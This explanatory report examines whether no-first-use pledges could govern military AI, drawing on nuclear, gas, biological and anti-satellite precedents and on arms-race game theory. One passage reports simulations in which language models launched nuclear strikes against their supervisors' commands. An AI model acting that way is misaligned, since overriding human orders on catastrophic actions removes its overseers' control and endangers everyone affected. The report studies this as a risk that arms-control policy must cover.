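# No-first-use pledges for AI in national security, and whether one state's restraint can last

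## What is a no-first-use pledge, and what would "first use" of AI mean?

A no-first-use pledge is a promise to keep a weapon but use it only after an opponent has used it. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. China made the first such public pledge in 1964 and is the only nuclear power whose pledge has no exceptions. Some writers on security have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence. One proposal concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Another is for the United States to promise that, if it gains a wide lead over the rest of the world in AI, it will not use that lead to destroy its rivals. States can exchange such promises, or one state can make its promise alone. Unilateral restraint means holding back without a prior agreement that the rival will do the same, and China's nuclear pledge is an example.

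### The parts of the pledge

*No-First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Chambers, Milne and colleagues, 2021), a study that the US Congress required, defines a nuclear no-first-use pledge as a nuclear power's promise not to use nuclear weapons except in response to an adversary's nuclear attack. The state keeps its weapons and threatens to retaliate.

The pledge concerns only intentions, because the state keeps the weapon. *'No First Use' and Nuclear Weapons*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that such a pledge does not by itself affect what a state can do, and that no diplomatic arrangement can verify or enforce it. For example, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, repeats the promise of no first use "at any time and under any circumstances". The same chapter describes improvements in early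 warning, missile penetration and rapid response, but a force that can fire quickly after an attack can also fire first. Chambers and colleagues found that no nuclear state's pledge has ever been taken at face value, least of all by its adversaries.

A no-first-use pledge must rule out something both sides can recognise, and states rule out different things. India promises not to strike first with nuclear weapons, but its 2003 doctrine keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. A no-first-use pledge keeps the threat to retaliate, whereas a ban on all use lets a state keep the weapon but forbids using it even in reply to the same weapon. *Beyond Deadlock* (Zając 2022) lists China among the states that have endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons, though China endorses a ban only on their use.

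A ban on possession goes further and removes the weapon. Under the Treaty of Pelindaba, African states promise not to research, make, stockpile or possess nuclear explosives. A pause in development prevents the weapon from being built, at least for a time. Zając prefers renewable pauses of several years for some kinds of autonomous weapon, because nobody yet knows whether engineers can make these weapons comply with the laws of war. The opening article of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has no such time limit. It would commit parties not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by any means, so a state that complied would have no such system to hold in reserve.

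A rule that a human must decide differs from a no-first-use pledge because it governs how a state uses force, whether the state is attacking or retaliating. Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty on autonomous weapons contains a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, separate from its bans on developing, producing and using certain systems.

Zając gives the fullest argument for choosing a no-first-use pledge over these alternatives. Suppose autonomous weapons come to dominate some kinds of combat but still cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. A government that refused to build them would leave its country defenceless, but using them freely would break the laws of war. Zając's solution is to field the weapons and promise not to use them first. If nearly all states did so, they would pay for weapons they never planned to use, but they would not have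 to rely on each other to obey a ban or bear the cost of monitoring it. This is plausible, since a state with its own stockpile has less to fear from a rival's hidden one. However, the weapons would exist in large numbers and could be stolen or cause accidents. Zając also limits the argument to weapons that cannot comply with the law. If they could, the pledge would be as misplaced as one about precision-guided bombs is today.

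### Why states might want such a promise

States arm partly because of the security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself look to its rival like preparations for attack, so the rival arms too, and both end up less safe even if neither wants a war. AI makes defence and attack especially hard to tell apart, since a program that searches a state's own networks for weaknesses can also search an enemy's. Private companies' work can also cause alarm. DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. According to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

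The dilemma is most dangerous in a crisis. Gerson, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, argued in 2010 that the United States should give up the option of using nuclear weapons first. Gerson was concerned about the fear of a first strike, an attack meant to prevent or sharply limit the victim's retaliation. A state that expects to lose its weapons has a motive to fire them early, so Gerson thought this fear raises the risk of nuclear escalation whether or not it is justified.

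Secure retaliation, which means having forces that would survive a surprise attack and could still strike back, reduces that fear and allows a state to wait. For decades, China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which would ostensibly have made preparations for first use easy to detect. Keeping them apart also delays any launch, and a state can accept that delay only if it trusts that enough of its force would survive an attack.

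A large lead in AI might remove that safety. Patell and Guest discuss a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Against a nuclear power, the holder would need to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and they think it is far from clear that AI could achieve this. Even if it could not, a state that expected to lose its power to retaliate within a few years might launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Patell and Guest note that such a state might even accept a risk of nuclear war if it thought its survival was at stake.

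The leading state could try to remove the motive by promising not to threaten its rivals' existence, even if it gained the power to do so. Patell and Guest distinguish this promise from a decision not to build the lead. The promise helps only if it is a credible commitment, one that others believe the state will keep. In game theory, that belief requires that keeping the promise will be in the state's own interest when the time comes. One way to earn belief is through costly signals, which are acts that convey intentions or change incentives because they require the state to give something up. Earning belief is difficult because the promise concerns a future in which the state may be far stronger and have different leaders.

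### Why a pledge cannot simply name "AI"

A nuclear explosion is a single, unmistakable event, and no state has caused one in war since 1945. AI has no comparable first use that states have yet to make. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, describe it as an all-purpose technology that armed forces can apply at every stage from observing to acting, such as analysing images, suggesting courses of action and guiding weapons in the field. The US Defense Department's strategy for connecting its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information for commanders. It is therefore too late to promise not to be the first to use AI in national security. Sweijs and Romansky advise governments to pick a definition of AI that suits the purpose of a norm and to stop looking for a perfect one, which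 for a no-first-use pledge means naming the specific act it covers.

Even "autonomous weapon" is too broad. Israel's Harpy missile searches for enemy radars and attacks them on its own, so it is an autonomous weapon under Zając's definition, yet it causes little of the concern raised by machines that hunt people. A pledge meant to address that concern would have to refer to human targets.

Outsiders also struggle to observe how AI is used. Sweijs and Romansky explain that a system with AI may look the same as one without it, may switch between modes, and may receive new software after an inspection. When Israel used the targeting tools known as The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, it was unclear how far the software had determined the choice of targets. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how nuclear inspectors solved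 a similar problem. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do, and Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for reading a model's inner workings do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

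A nuclear pledge also assumes that first use would follow a leader's order. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might act without one. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which language models launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisors' commands. The models were older and the scenarios were invented, so the results are evidence that such a failure is possible, but little evidence of how often current systems would fail. Still, a pledge would have to cover what a state's agents do whether or not anyone ordered it, because otherwise a government could excuse any breach as a malfunction.

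### Acts that a pledge could name

The following six acts are specific enough to consider. A "strategic" cyberattack here means one large enough to cripple a country's essential services or armed forces.

| Act | Who could see a breach | Retaliation in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a weapon choose human targets | The forces under attack and anyone who recovers the weapon, though they may be unable to prove that no person chose the target | Using weapons that choose targets among the attacker's forces |
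| Opening a covert influence campaign run by AI | Online platforms, researchers and intelligence agencies, perhaps months later | A covert campaign aimed at the attacker's public |
| Launching a strategic cyberattack run by AI agents | The victim, who sees the damage but perhaps not the culprit or the part that AI played | A comparable attack on the attacker's networks |
| Sabotaging a rival's AI laboratory | The laboratory's staff, if they can tell sabotage from an ordinary fault | Sabotage of the attacker's laboratories |
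| Giving a machine a nuclear decision | Almost nobody outside the chain of command | Giving a machine one's own nuclear decision |
| Using an AI lead to disarm a rival | The victim, perhaps only once the attack has begun | None, if the attack succeeds |

The hardest part of a breach to prove is often that AI was involved. A blackout is obvious, but the victim may never learn whether AI agents or human hackers caused it. A pledge not to cripple power grids by any means would therefore be easier to monitor than a pledge not to cripple them with AI. A pledge on autonomous weapons cannot drop the reference to AI in the same way, because people object specifically to a machine choosing a human target.

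A pledge not to sabotage AI laboratories first could conflict with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for keeping the peace in which states would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Fujimoto and Benz compare the scheme to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can win a war. But MAIM calls for sabotage before the rival has attacked anyone, so a state could rely on that threat and also promise never to sabotage first only if the pledge counted the bid for dominance as the first move.

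Retaliation in kind makes no sense for nuclear decisions, because a state that automated its own nuclear forces in response to a rival would only add to the danger. Zając argues that nobody would gain from automating nuclear warfare, in which case each side has its own reasons to abstain. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That is closer to a no-escalation commitment, a promise not to move a conflict to a more dangerous level, than to a no-first-use pledge.

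Another reason the threat of retaliation cannot enforce a promise not to disarm a rival is that a successful breach destroys the rival's means of retaliating. Something else would have to make the leading state keep its word, such as its own laws, its allies, or limits built into its technology.

### Four tests for a pledge

Sweijs and Romansky argue that norms tangibly affect states only if they can be adopted, verified and enforced. Those conditions lead to four tests for a no-first-use pledge.

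**Is the act defined?** Both sides should be able to say in advance whether a given event would count as first use. This is easy for a nuclear detonation but may not be possible for an influence campaign. Governments already use software to write, translate and target their messages, and there is no obvious point at which a campaign becomes "run by AI".

The victim of a breach has to notice it and identify who did it while a response can still make a difference. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to make a judgment, The News International reported in *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Proof of covert election influence may not arrive until after the election.

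A state can sometimes respond to the first use of a weapon without using the same weapon. Zając observes that an army with proper protective gear could defeat an enemy that used chemical weapons without using them itself. A state in that position can give up the weapon altogether, so it doesn't need a no-first-use pledge. The pledge suits weapons that only a similar weapon can counter, and it requires that enough of the victim's forces survive the attack to respond with their own.

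How much a state gives up by pledging no first use depends on which use of AI the pledge covers. A state that lets its enemy send autonomous weapons first might lose a battle, but if it waits for a rival to exploit a decisive strategic advantage, it might lose the ability to respond at all. It also depends on how strong the state is relative to its rivals. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center finds that nuclear powers tend to reject no first use when they feel weaker than their opponents, or fear becoming so, and rely on the threat of striking first to make up for their conventional weakness. If the pattern carries over to AI, the state that is behind will be harder to persuade.

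## What happened to earlier pledges of restraint?

China, the Soviet Union and India have each promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia withdrew the Soviet promise in 1993, while China's and India's still stand. States have also refrained, by agreement or on their own, from using poison gas, keeping biological weapons or blowing up satellites in tests.

### China's pledge and its growing arsenal

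China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first in 1964, when it first tested one. Nuclear powers with weak conventional (non-nuclear) forces usually reject such a pledge, but China made it while its army was only beginning to modernise. Tannenwald (2019) argues in *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy* that China's leaders mainly wanted to show that their small arsenal was defensive and to avoid an arms race like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Pacific Forum (2025) instead explains the pledge as an attempt to deflect criticism of China for building a bomb after saying it would not. Both explanations could be true. China had too few weapons to gain anything by striking first, so it gave up little by promising not to.

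China gave up more to act on its no-first-use pledge than to make it. It stored its warheads apart from its missiles and for decades did without battlefield nuclear weapons. According to Tannenwald, it also spent heavily on conventional forces so that it would not have to consider nuclear escalation in a conventional war. The United States never reciprocated. China was still testing nuclear weapons when it proposed a no-first-use treaty in 1994, and Pacific Forum regards the proposal as a distraction from those tests.

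China's once-small nuclear arsenal has grown. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China has about 620 warheads and count roughly 350 new missile silos. The US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In 2018 the retired Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang argued that China could not abandon its no-first-use pledge without greatly expanding its arsenal. The expansion has since begun, so Mount (2024) thinks it is fair to ask whether Beijing will keep the pledge or change its meaning.

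Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China's leaders have sized their nuclear force since the 1960s according to which country they considered their main adversary, and are now applying the same strategy to a new one. A larger force is also more likely to survive a first strike, so the number of warheads is weak evidence of whether China will keep its no-first-use pledge.

Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, looked for specific signs that China was moving away from its no-first-use pledge and found two. China had mounted an estimated 24 warheads on missiles, and some units were practising at high alert. But Cheng found no exercises that rehearsed first use and no growth in the minority of Chinese writers who oppose the pledge. Chinese missile troops train on the assumption that an enemy has already used nuclear weapons, and they practise in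 simulated radioactive contamination. China's 2013 defence white paper omitted the pledge, which caused alarm abroad, but later papers restored it.

China also seems to be preparing to launch on warning, which means firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that the US Defense Department asserts this, but China's 2025 white paper stops short of confirming it. A state that launched on a correct warning would arguably keep its no-first-use pledge, but if the warning were false, it would unintentionally have used nuclear weapons first.

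The pledge may also have unwritten exceptions. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said in private that China could use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. A Chinese military text from 2004 lists situations in which China might make nuclear threats, including conventional attacks on its major cities, but it also reaffirms the pledge. Cheng thinks the leadership would consider first use only if the regime's survival were at stake. In June 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson called the policy "stable, consistent and predictable", according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable* (2026). The pledge has lasted 62 years, but China has never been close to losing a major war in that time.

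### The Soviet pledge and its withdrawal

In June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister read out a message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, at the United Nations. Brezhnev (1982), in *Message from L.I. Brezhnev*, made a unilateral promise that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons, with immediate effect. He hinted that this restraint might become conditional, adding that Soviet policy would continue to take account of how the other nuclear powers acted.

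Moscow gave up little by promising not to use nuclear weapons first, because its generals believed they could win a war in Europe with conventional forces. The United States refused to match the promise for the same reason. NZPA-Reuter's *Kremlin N-arms pledge* quotes Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, who had said that April that no first use would be "tantamount to making Europe safe for conventional aggression".

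Many in the West thought the Soviet pledge was propaganda, and the Los Angeles Times' *New Hot Air After Old?* later called it "no more than hot air". Former Soviet officers interviewed for a Pentagon contractor's study said the Soviet Union had never intended to start a nuclear war and had followed a no-first-use policy since the mid-1970s. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) later published the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. However, Soviet planners had long kept the option of pre-emption, which meant firing first at an enemy who seemed about to fire. Brezhnev renounced that option around 1980, but the study concluded that the military had apparently never abandoned it completely.

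Former officers have reasons to describe their plans as defensive, so the interviews are not conclusive. Still, the interviews suggest that a pledge can be mostly sincere and reassure no one. Soviet planners assumed that NATO would already be preparing to strike, so they did not regard pre-emption as starting a nuclear war, but a pre-emptive strike would still have broken a no-first-use pledge.

Russia dropped the pledge in November 1993. Its conventional forces had deteriorated after the collapse of the Soviet Union, and Tannenwald thinks this, together with the American refusal to reciprocate, led its leaders to rely more on nuclear weapons. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Drops No-First-Use Pledge on Its Nuclear Weapons*, Pavel Grachev, the defence minister, instead justified the change by asking whether France or the United States had any other policy, and by saying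 that the Soviet Union and Russia were "two different states". The new doctrine still promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless they attacked Russia or its allies and either had a treaty of alliance with a nuclear power or attacked jointly with one.

### India's qualified pledge

India adopted its no-first-use pledge in 1999, the year after it tested nuclear weapons. It has a much larger conventional army than Pakistan, so it had little need to threaten first use. Pakistan depends on nuclear weapons to offset that army and refused to make the same promise. According to Tannenwald, India still used its pledge to portray Pakistan as the less responsible power and to resist pressure to sign treaties that would limit its own arsenal.

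India's governments have since weakened the promise. The 2003 doctrine added the exception for major biological and chemical attacks. In 2019 Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that no government would move away from the pledge, but that August his defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that what happened in future would depend on circumstances. India keeps its warheads and missiles separate, which supports the pledge, though some analysts quoted by Tannenwald doubt that it predicts what Indian leaders would do in a war.

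### Why the United States has never given a nuclear pledge

American officials considered and rejected a nuclear no-first-use pledge as early as 1950. The policy paper NSC-68 warned that Moscow would interpret such a declaration as an admission of weakness, and that allies would think the United States meant to abandon them. In 1982 four former senior officials, including the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, urged NATO to adopt the policy. They argued that nobody could be confident of keeping even a small nuclear attack from escalating.

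Officials under President Bill Clinton initially suggested that a review of nuclear forces might include a no-first-use pledge, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), but the review left the old policy in place. In 2010 President Barack Obama's administration declined to declare that deterring nuclear attack was the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons. Obama considered a no-first-use pledge again in 2016 but did not make one, largely because allies in Europe and Asia objected. The Biden administration also rejected such a pledge in its 2022 review.

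Gerson argues for a no-first-use pledge by examining what the United States could gain from a first nuclear strike. A strike might stop a conventional invasion, but by 2010 no country could defeat the United States in a major conventional war. A nuclear threat might deter a chemical or biological attack, but Gerson considers it less believable than the threat of an overwhelming conventional response, especially against a state that could reply with nuclear weapons. The United States might also try to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch, but the fear of such an attack is Gerson's main reason for wanting a pledge.

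Critics of a U.S. nuclear no-first-use pledge see the benefits as speculative and the losses as immediate. *How to Make the U.S. Military Weak Again* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a hypothetical chemical attack that kills hundreds of thousands of people in San Francisco and a cyberattack that cripples America's nuclear infrastructure. A pledge would forbid a nuclear response to either, and an enemy who knew this might be more willing to attack. Critics also worry that allies who lost faith in American protection would build their own nuclear weapons. Pacific Forum adds that a pledge could embolden China to start a war over Taiwan.

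Both sides claim support from the 1991 Gulf War. James Baker, then secretary of state, deliberately gave Iraq the impression that using chemical or biological weapons could bring nuclear retaliation, and Iraq did not use them. Tannenwald agrees with the political scientist Scott Sagan that the nuclear threat was probably not the reason. Baker had also threatened to remove the Iraqi regime, and that threat alone might have deterred it, so this case cannot show which threat worked.

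The argument from conventional superiority has also weakened since Gerson made it. Gerson acknowledged that the balance of forces near a possible battlefield can matter more than the overall balance. Around Taiwan, China has the advantage of proximity, and its military is much stronger than it was in 2010. Allies in the region have more reason than before to want the nuclear option kept open.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Do Unto Others* (2013) proposes an intermediate position, in which the United States would reserve first use for threats to its own survival or that of its allies, and renounce any attempt to disarm Russia or China. This would address the fear that most concerns Gerson without withdrawing nuclear protection from allies. It is also close to what Patell and Guest want a leader in AI to promise, since it rules out an attack on a rival's means of retaliation but allows other uses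 of force.

### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but allowed states to keep them. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others joined with reservations that bound them only towards other parties to the protocol and left them free to use gas against an enemy that used it first. For those states, the protocol was in effect a no-first-use agreement. The United States did not ratify it until 1975, but President Franklin Roosevelt made a similar promise in 1943.

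In the Second World War, armies almost never used gas on Europe's battlefields, even though the main powers had large stocks. One explanation is fear of retaliation. In 1942 Winston Churchill warned that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Germany had developed nerve agents, and its leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on the habits of armies. Officers saw gas as foreign to the kind of war they wanted to fight, so they neglected to train and equip their troops for it, which made gas less attractive when war came. Gas also suited fast-moving offensives poorly, because attackers would have had to cross the ground they had contaminated. Richard Price, another political scientist, emphasises a taboo, strengthened by the protocol, that made gas harder to treat as an ordinary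 weapon.

The taboo can't be the whole explanation. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas in its camps, and Britain planned to break its promise by using mustard gas against German troops if they landed in 1940. In 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against such attacks mainly on military grounds. Fear of retaliation better explains where gas was used. Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to the protocol, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used it in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Iraq later used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 replaced the promise not to use gas first with a ban on possession and a system of inspections.

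### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. This went much further than a no-first-use pledge, but the country gave up little. The armed forces doubted that they could use such weapons reliably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Its officials also had an interest in discouraging weapons that poorer states could make cheaply.

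The decision seemed to succeed at first. The United States destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

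Some officials in the Soviet biological weapons programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. That belief would have been hard to dispel, since a laboratory that develops vaccines looks much like one that develops weapons. Soviet work on biological weapons had begun decades before 1969, so American restraint did not create the threat, though it also failed to end it. The United States could tolerate being deceived because its security did not depend on biological weapons.

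### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to respond but did not make the American steps conditional on a response. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty.

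Bush and Gorbachev each had their own reasons to act. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved in July 1991, so many of the American weapons in Europe could now reach only friendly or newly independent countries. The failed coup in Moscow that August had raised the danger that the government would lose control of warheads scattered across the Soviet republics. Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev a way to withdraw them without appearing to disarm alone.

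The drawback of this speed was that the measures included no verification. American officials later complained that Russia had not shown it had completed all its promised cuts, and Russia kept a much larger stock of tactical weapons than the United States. In 2023 Russia said it had placed some of these weapons in Belarus. Even so, no other case considered here produced so large a response from a rival so quickly.

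### The moratorium on anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth directly at a satellite. It could still keep such missiles, test them without hitting anything and use them in a war. The United States gave up little by making this promise, as it had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite this way.

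In December 2022, 155 states voted for a United Nations resolution that called on countries to commit not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. By late 2023, 37 states had made the commitment, including the United States and all 27 members of the European Union. Of these, only the United States had ever carried out such a test. Russia, China and India, the only other countries that had, were the ones whose tests the United States most wanted to prevent, and none of them had joined by the end of the year.

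### Which pledges held?

The table applies the four tests from the previous section. The fourth test is how much the state was giving up when it made the promise.

| Case | Clear act? | Breach visible in time? | Could the victim respond? | What did the state give up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's nuclear pledge | Yes | Yes, once weapons were used | Its main rivals could | Little | Has stood since 1964 |
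| Soviet nuclear pledge | Yes | Yes, though plans to pre-empt were secret | Yes | Little | Russia withdrew it in 1993 |
| India's nuclear pledge | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Pakistan could | Little | Still stands, with more doubt |
| Gas on Europe's battlefields | Yes | Yes | Yes, in kind | Little | Held almost completely |
| Gas in Ethiopia | Yes | Yes | No | An advantage over a weaker army | Italy broke its promise |
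| Biological weapons | Partly | No | Yes, by other means | Little | The Soviet Union cheated |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little | Moscow largely reciprocated |
| Anti-satellite tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, with its own tests | Little | Allies joined but rivals did not |

Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. They are famous, and states tend to promise restraint where they have little to give up. Unannounced restraint is harder to find, and a secret breach looks like success until someone exposes it, as happened with the ban on biological weapons. The nuclear pledges are also hard to credit with preventing nuclear use, because the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have never made a general no-first-use pledge and have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 either. Something other than the pledges, such as fear of retaliation, may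 explain why no state has.

With those limits in mind, the ability to retaliate best explains the difference between the two gas cases. The same protocol covered Ethiopia and the European powers, but Italy used gas against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate. Visibility mattered most for biological weapons, because a state could build a large programme and still appear to comply. How much states gave up by making a pledge says less about whether it lasted, because nearly all of them gave up little at first, but how much they gave up by keeping it helps explain why pledges end. Russia abandoned its pledge after its army had weakened, which suggests that a pledge on AI would also be at risk if the balance of power shifted against the state that made it.

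One state's restraint was rarely enough to change a rival's behaviour. Moscow reciprocated in 1991, when it already had strong reasons to withdraw its weapons, but it expanded its biological programme after 1969 and rejected the satellite moratorium in 2022. None of the eight cases involved an act as hard to define as an AI-run influence campaign, so they offer little guidance on whether a pledge against one could last.

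## When does restraint survive in models of an arms race?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why states that could retaliate with gas were safer from it than Ethiopia was. We can also use it to examine whether the same reasoning applies to AI. The payoffs in such models are illustrative, since nobody can measure what a government would gain from winning a race, but the models can show what restraint depends on.

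### A single choice

Suppose two states each decide once whether to hold back or race, and neither sees the other's decision first. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does best by racing against a rival that holds back, and worst by holding back against a rival that races. Both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The first number in each cell below is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

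| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so unconditional restraint is never a best reply. The only equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would change alone, is for both to race. Each then gets 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back.

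*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this game to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone to work on safety becomes less secure, so both states cut safety work to the minimum. However, the security formula omits the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both states, and adding it can change the game.

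### Repeated choices

Rival states usually face each other again, so they can punish cheating. Suppose each state adopts a form of conditional restraint in which it holds back until the other races, and from then on races forever. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values the next round compared with the present one. It is high for a patient state, but falls if the contest may end soon.

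A state that keeps its word receives 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − δ). A cheater receives 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint holds if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the temptation to cheat (5), R is the reward of mutual restraint (3) and P is the punishment of a mutual race (1). With these payoffs, the threshold is 0.5. Unconditional restraint still fails, because a rival that never faces punishment can collect 5 in every round. Conditional restraint also fails if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither can punish cheating in that round, so both will cheat. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

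Punishment also has to come soon enough. If cheating goes unseen for k rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each round, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With k = 4, δ must be at least 0.84, and with k = 12 it must be at least 0.94. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) considers a related case where cheating sets off an alarm only some of the time and the first alarm ends cooperation. With the payoffs above and no false alarms, if cheating has a one-in-four chance of being detected in each round, δ must be at least 0.8. States can therefore tolerate imperfect monitoring if they care enough about the future.

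### A win that ends the contest

The model so far assumes that a state can always retaliate when the other cheats. Suppose instead that a cheater wins for good with probability q, and that such a win is worth 100 in total. With δ = 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30. Cheating that fails to win is worth 14, made up of 5 at once and 9 from the mutual race that follows. The expected value of cheating is therefore 14(1 − q) + 100q, or 14 + 86q, so restraint holds only if q is at most about 0.19.

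Patience does little to sustain restraint. At δ = 0.9, a total of 100 equals 10 in every round forever, so a patient state also values winning more. Even as δ approaches 1, restraint fails once q exceeds about 0.22. Slow detection makes restraint much harder to sustain. If cheating that fails to win goes undetected for four rounds, the limit on q at δ = 0.9 falls from 0.19 to about 0.08.

For AI, the main question is how large q is. Secure nuclear forces keep q close to zero, but a decisive strategic advantage could make it large. The value of q depends on the act as well as the technology. A covert influence campaign would rarely settle a contest between great powers, so the ordinary repeated game fits a pledge against such campaigns fairly well. A state that pledges not to use an AI lead to disarm a rival would be much more tempted to break its pledge.

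In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would allow a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. He argues that the attacker could not test such a complex operation in real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements and systems cut off from outside networks. If so, q is small and restraint is much easier to sustain. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly put its rival's q at 0.3 would expect the rival to cheat and might strike or race first.

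### When both sides prefer restraint

In the stag hunt, a game named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, players have no temptation to cheat on a restrained rival. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. They therefore prefer to wait for the stag unless they doubt that the others will stay, in which case they chase hares.

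| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A now gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Let p be the probability that B holds back. A's expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so holding back is at least as good as racing if p is at least 2/3. This holds without any threat of punishment, even if the game is played only once. However, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, and two states that distrust each other can remain in it even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

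Unilateral restraint therefore makes sense in a stag hunt if the state has good reason to expect its rival to hold back too. Signalling models describe how a state might create that expectation.

### Models of a race to build advanced AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. In this model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains that enmity measures how bad a competitor considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A competitor with the highest enmity considers the two equally bad, so it has little reason to play safe when it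 is behind.

A later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), divides the race into many steps. Developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. The disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. This assumption may fit an ordinary product failure, but it leaves out the possibility that one side's mistake could ruin both, which is the main reason for rivals to hold back together.

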